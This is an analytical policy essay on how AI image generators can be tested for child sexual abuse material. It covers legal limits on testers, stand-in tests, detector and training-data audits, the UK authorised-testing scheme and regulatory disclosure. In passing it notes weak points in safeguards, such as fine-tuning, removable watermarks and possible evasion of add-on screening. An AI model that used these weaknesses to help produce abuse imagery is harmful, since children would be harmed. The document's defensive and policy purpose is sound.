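Building a detector normally takes many examples of what it should detect, and most researchers cannot lawfully hold CSAM. Kale and colleagues summarise who can do what, mainly under American law:

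| | Hold CSAM | Use hash lists | Train software on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exceptions for companies are narrow. In some cases, a company may be able to turn CSAM found on its own platform into numerical summaries and train a detector on them.

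Only the police can do everything in the table, and they may lack the money or technical expertise to assess AI models. Hotlines can give other organisations limited, secure access to CSAM for building detectors, but they can't test whether a model will generate more.

### What the lawful substitutes can show

A tester can replace the illegal combination with a harmless one, as Creţu and colleagues did with children wearing glasses. If a model passes, it failed to combine those two concepts under the conditions of the test. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, give two reasons why the result might not carry over to CSAM. A model may represent the illegal content differently from the stand-in, and offenders may customise models in ways that the test does not copy. (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery of adults.)

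Even with a stand-in, the result depends heavily on how researchers test. In one experiment by Kale and colleagues, a model trained on 1,000 pictures of people in glasses produced a blonde person in glasses about 1.5 per cent of the time. In another, which used black hair and a different way of generating pictures, a model trained on 250 pictures of glasses produced the combination more than 25 per cent of the time. The comparison is not exact because the hair colours differed. Kale and colleagues distinguish between what a model tends to produce and what it can produce. A test of the first can make a model look much safer than it would be in the hands of a determined user.

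A body with legal authority could check a stand-in by testing, say, ten models on both the harmless combination and the illegal one. If the models ranked in roughly the same order on both, other researchers could use the stand-in with more confidence.

Developers can also test age detection on ordinary pictures and the detection of sexual content on legal pictures of adults. OpenAI's published classifier results are of this kind. Suppose one detector catches 98 per cent of children and another catches 97 per cent of sexual pictures. If illegal images were no harder to classify than the test pictures, the first detector would miss 2 per cent of them and the second 3 per cent, so at least 95 per cent would be flagged by both. But illegal images may well be harder, since an age detector could have learned to rely on clothes or surroundings that they lack. Good results on both tests therefore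 do not guarantee the 95 per cent.

The same approach works for image generators. A model that cannot produce adult sexual content probably lacks much of what it would need to produce AI-CSAM. That is more reassuring than a good detector score, but only until someone fine-tunes the model.

A developer can disconnect the image generator and test whether the text check rejects written requests for CSAM. An outsider who has only the live service can't test this safely, because a missed request could produce an image. A pass means the check recognises the requests on the tester's list, but Kale and colleagues warn that such lists may not reflect what offenders write. They want companies to share real examples through trusted organisations. A text test also can't show what the generator would make from a request that sounds harmless.

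An auditor can also inspect training records to check where a developer got its pictures, which hash lists it used and what it did with the matches. If the records are complete and the lists are current, a clean result shows that the developer removed exact copies of known CSAM. The training data could still contain abuse images that no hotline has seen, and the model could still produce abuse imagery by combining concepts from legal pictures.

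When there are no records of the training data, researchers can sometimes tell from a finished model whether it was trained on a particular picture. Mai and colleagues say that these methods are not yet reliable enough for legal use, where a false positive could help convict someone. The methods work better on small add-ons trained on a few pictures, which people often use to make custom abuse models. But the investigator has to know which picture to look for.

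Researchers have also found a way to screen add-ons without producing any picture. They feed random noise through the model and use a classifier to look for patterns of internal activity typical of add-ons made for CSAM. A hosting site could run this on every upload. A general-purpose model could pass and still be capable of producing AI-CSAM, because the test looks only for signs that a file is specialised for abuse. It is also unclear how well the method would work against people trying to evade it.

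All of these methods help find unsafe models, since a model that fails a harmless test deserves suspicion, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Proving safety requires someone with legal authority to test for the illegal content itself.

### Authorised testing in the UK

In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal defence for people who test safeguards, in an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, now the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The bill had already provided for tests of suspected abuse-image generators. The Act also lets ministers authorise people to test whether any technology, including general-purpose models, could be used to create CSAM. The defence can cover making and possessing the images, and it extends to extreme pornography and intimate images of adults.

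The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which explains the amendment, adds that ministers could authorise government staff. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, expects few organisations to be authorised.

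Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. They can also create offences, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the conditions. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the institute is still working on the conditions with the Home Office and outside experts. The conditions are meant to stop material leaking, limit what testers do and protect the testers' wellbeing.

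The power to create the defence came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers use it. Parliament must first approve detailed regulations, and ministers must then authorise each tester. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues described the scheme as not yet operational. A British developer who deliberately tried to make its model produce CSAM would therefore still risk prosecution. (The official text of the Act also lists the new offence of making or possessing an abuse-image generator as not yet in force.)

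The conditions will have to settle how many illegal images a test may produce. Suppose testers must stop at the first success, and it comes on attempt 200. The true success rate could then be anywhere from about one in 8,000 to one in 54. A more precise estimate needs more successes. With *k* successes, when success is rare, the margin of error as a share of the estimate is roughly

1.96 ÷ √k

To reduce the margin of error to 20 per cent, testers would need to generate about 96 illegal images, however well protected the model was. Software could count and delete the images so nobody had to look at them, but it would need to recognise CSAM reliably, which is partly what the test is meant to check.

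A pass-or-fail test would produce far fewer images. To check that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, testers could make up to 3,000 attempts, stopping and failing the model at the first success. Each test would then produce at most one illegal image. But the test is harsh, because a model with a success rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would still fail about a quarter of the time.

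The main criticism of the scheme is that it permits testing without requiring it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory. She has a good point, because the developers who volunteer will probably be the careful ones, while a company with a badly protected model has little reason to pay a fee and document its failures. But a duty to test would be hard to meet before there are authorised testers and an agreed method, so starting with voluntary testing is defensible if a requirement follows.

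### The American position

Mai and colleagues found no testing exemption in American federal or state law. Producing an image in a successful test could be a federal crime, and the *Anderegg* ruling would not protect the tester, because it covers only possession at home. Some state laws may add to the risk. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess a tool designed for creating CSAM. That law could apply to a researcher who downloads a suspected abuse model to study it.

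Kale and colleagues want policymakers to let vetted institutions test models for CSAM under secure, limited conditions. They accept that this would need careful rules to prevent leaks and misuse and to limit harm to people exposed to the material. They leave the details of the legislation to later work.

They also consider the objection that existing safety methods would be good enough if the law allowed testing. They think legal changes must go together with technical progress. That seems right, because a few vetted institutions could examine the major models but not the thousands of models, apps and services that people create and upload every day. Hosting sites would still need automatic methods that produce no illegal images.

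### The AI Security Institute and Thorn protocol

The UK also has voluntary guidance on what companies should do before and after testing. On 17 December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*, a safety protocol on child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) written with AISI. It sets out steps for developers to make models harder to prompt or adapt for AI-CSAM. For hosting sites and other intermediaries, it suggests monitoring, access controls and ways to respond to misuse. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to detect CSAM reliably in training data and outputs.

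AISI presents the protocol as a companion to the testing scheme, because a test result is useful only if the developer acts on it.

In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether it would make the recommendations mandatory for all AI developers. The minister Kanishka Narayan did not commit to this in his reply, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He pointed to existing law and the planned testing defence, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed up to the principles of earlier versions. He added that no option had been ruled out.

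Signing up to principles is weak evidence that a company follows them. But the whole protocol would be hard to turn into law while parts of it depend on unsolved technical problems. The government could start by requiring companies to disclose which steps they have taken and what their tests found.

### What evidence a regulator could ask for

British ministers already have a way to impose such a requirement. Another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets them extend duties under the Online Safety Act to online services that generate content with AI, and give Ofcom powers to demand information and impose fines. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have put forward draft regulations before then. The power could close the gap that kept xAI outside Ofcom's investigation of Grok. It would be much less useful against a model running on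 someone's own computer, because that is not an online service.

A regulator can currently learn very little about safeguards from public documents. Kale and colleagues looked for published model or system cards for 14 widely used image and video generators. They found nine, and only two, both for OpenAI's Sora services, specifically discussed child safety and CSAM. The other developers may have safeguards that they don't describe.

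A regulator could ask for much more without requiring anyone to generate an illegal image:

- the hash lists a developer used on its training data, the number of matches and what happened to them
- the catch rate of its age detector for each age group, especially 16- and 17-year-olds, along with the number of pictures tested and the share of adults wrongly flagged
- the number of blocked requests, the share of flags that human reviewers confirmed, and the number of accounts closed as a result
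- for an open-weight model, the results of stand-in tests before and after fine-tuning, compared with models that people can already download.

Once authorised testing starts, the regulator could add the number of attempts and successes in each test. It would need to specify the method, because a company could otherwise choose easy requests. Kale and colleagues warn that a fixed test soon goes out of date as offenders change their behaviour, and that loosely worded rules tend to produce vague answers. One solution would be to fix the format of the results and let authorised testers update the requests, keeping some old ones so that results can be compared from year to year.

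Publishing full test results could help offenders find the weakest models. In computer security, researchers usually report a flaw privately and wait for a fix before they publish. Mai and colleagues note that no equivalent body coordinates this process for AI misuse, and that operators of nudify services profit from the abilities a researcher would report. A regulator could receive the details in confidence and publish the results after the developer has had time to fix the problem. Open-weight models need to be tested before release, while a fix is still possible.

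Kale and colleagues also suggest tracing AI-CSAM found in circulation back to the models that made it. This would measure how safeguards perform against real offenders, using images that already exist. Tracing depends on watermarks or other traces that offenders can often remove, so the traced images may come mostly from careless users. A popular model would also turn up more often simply because more people use it, so investigators would need to compare each model's traced images with its number of users.
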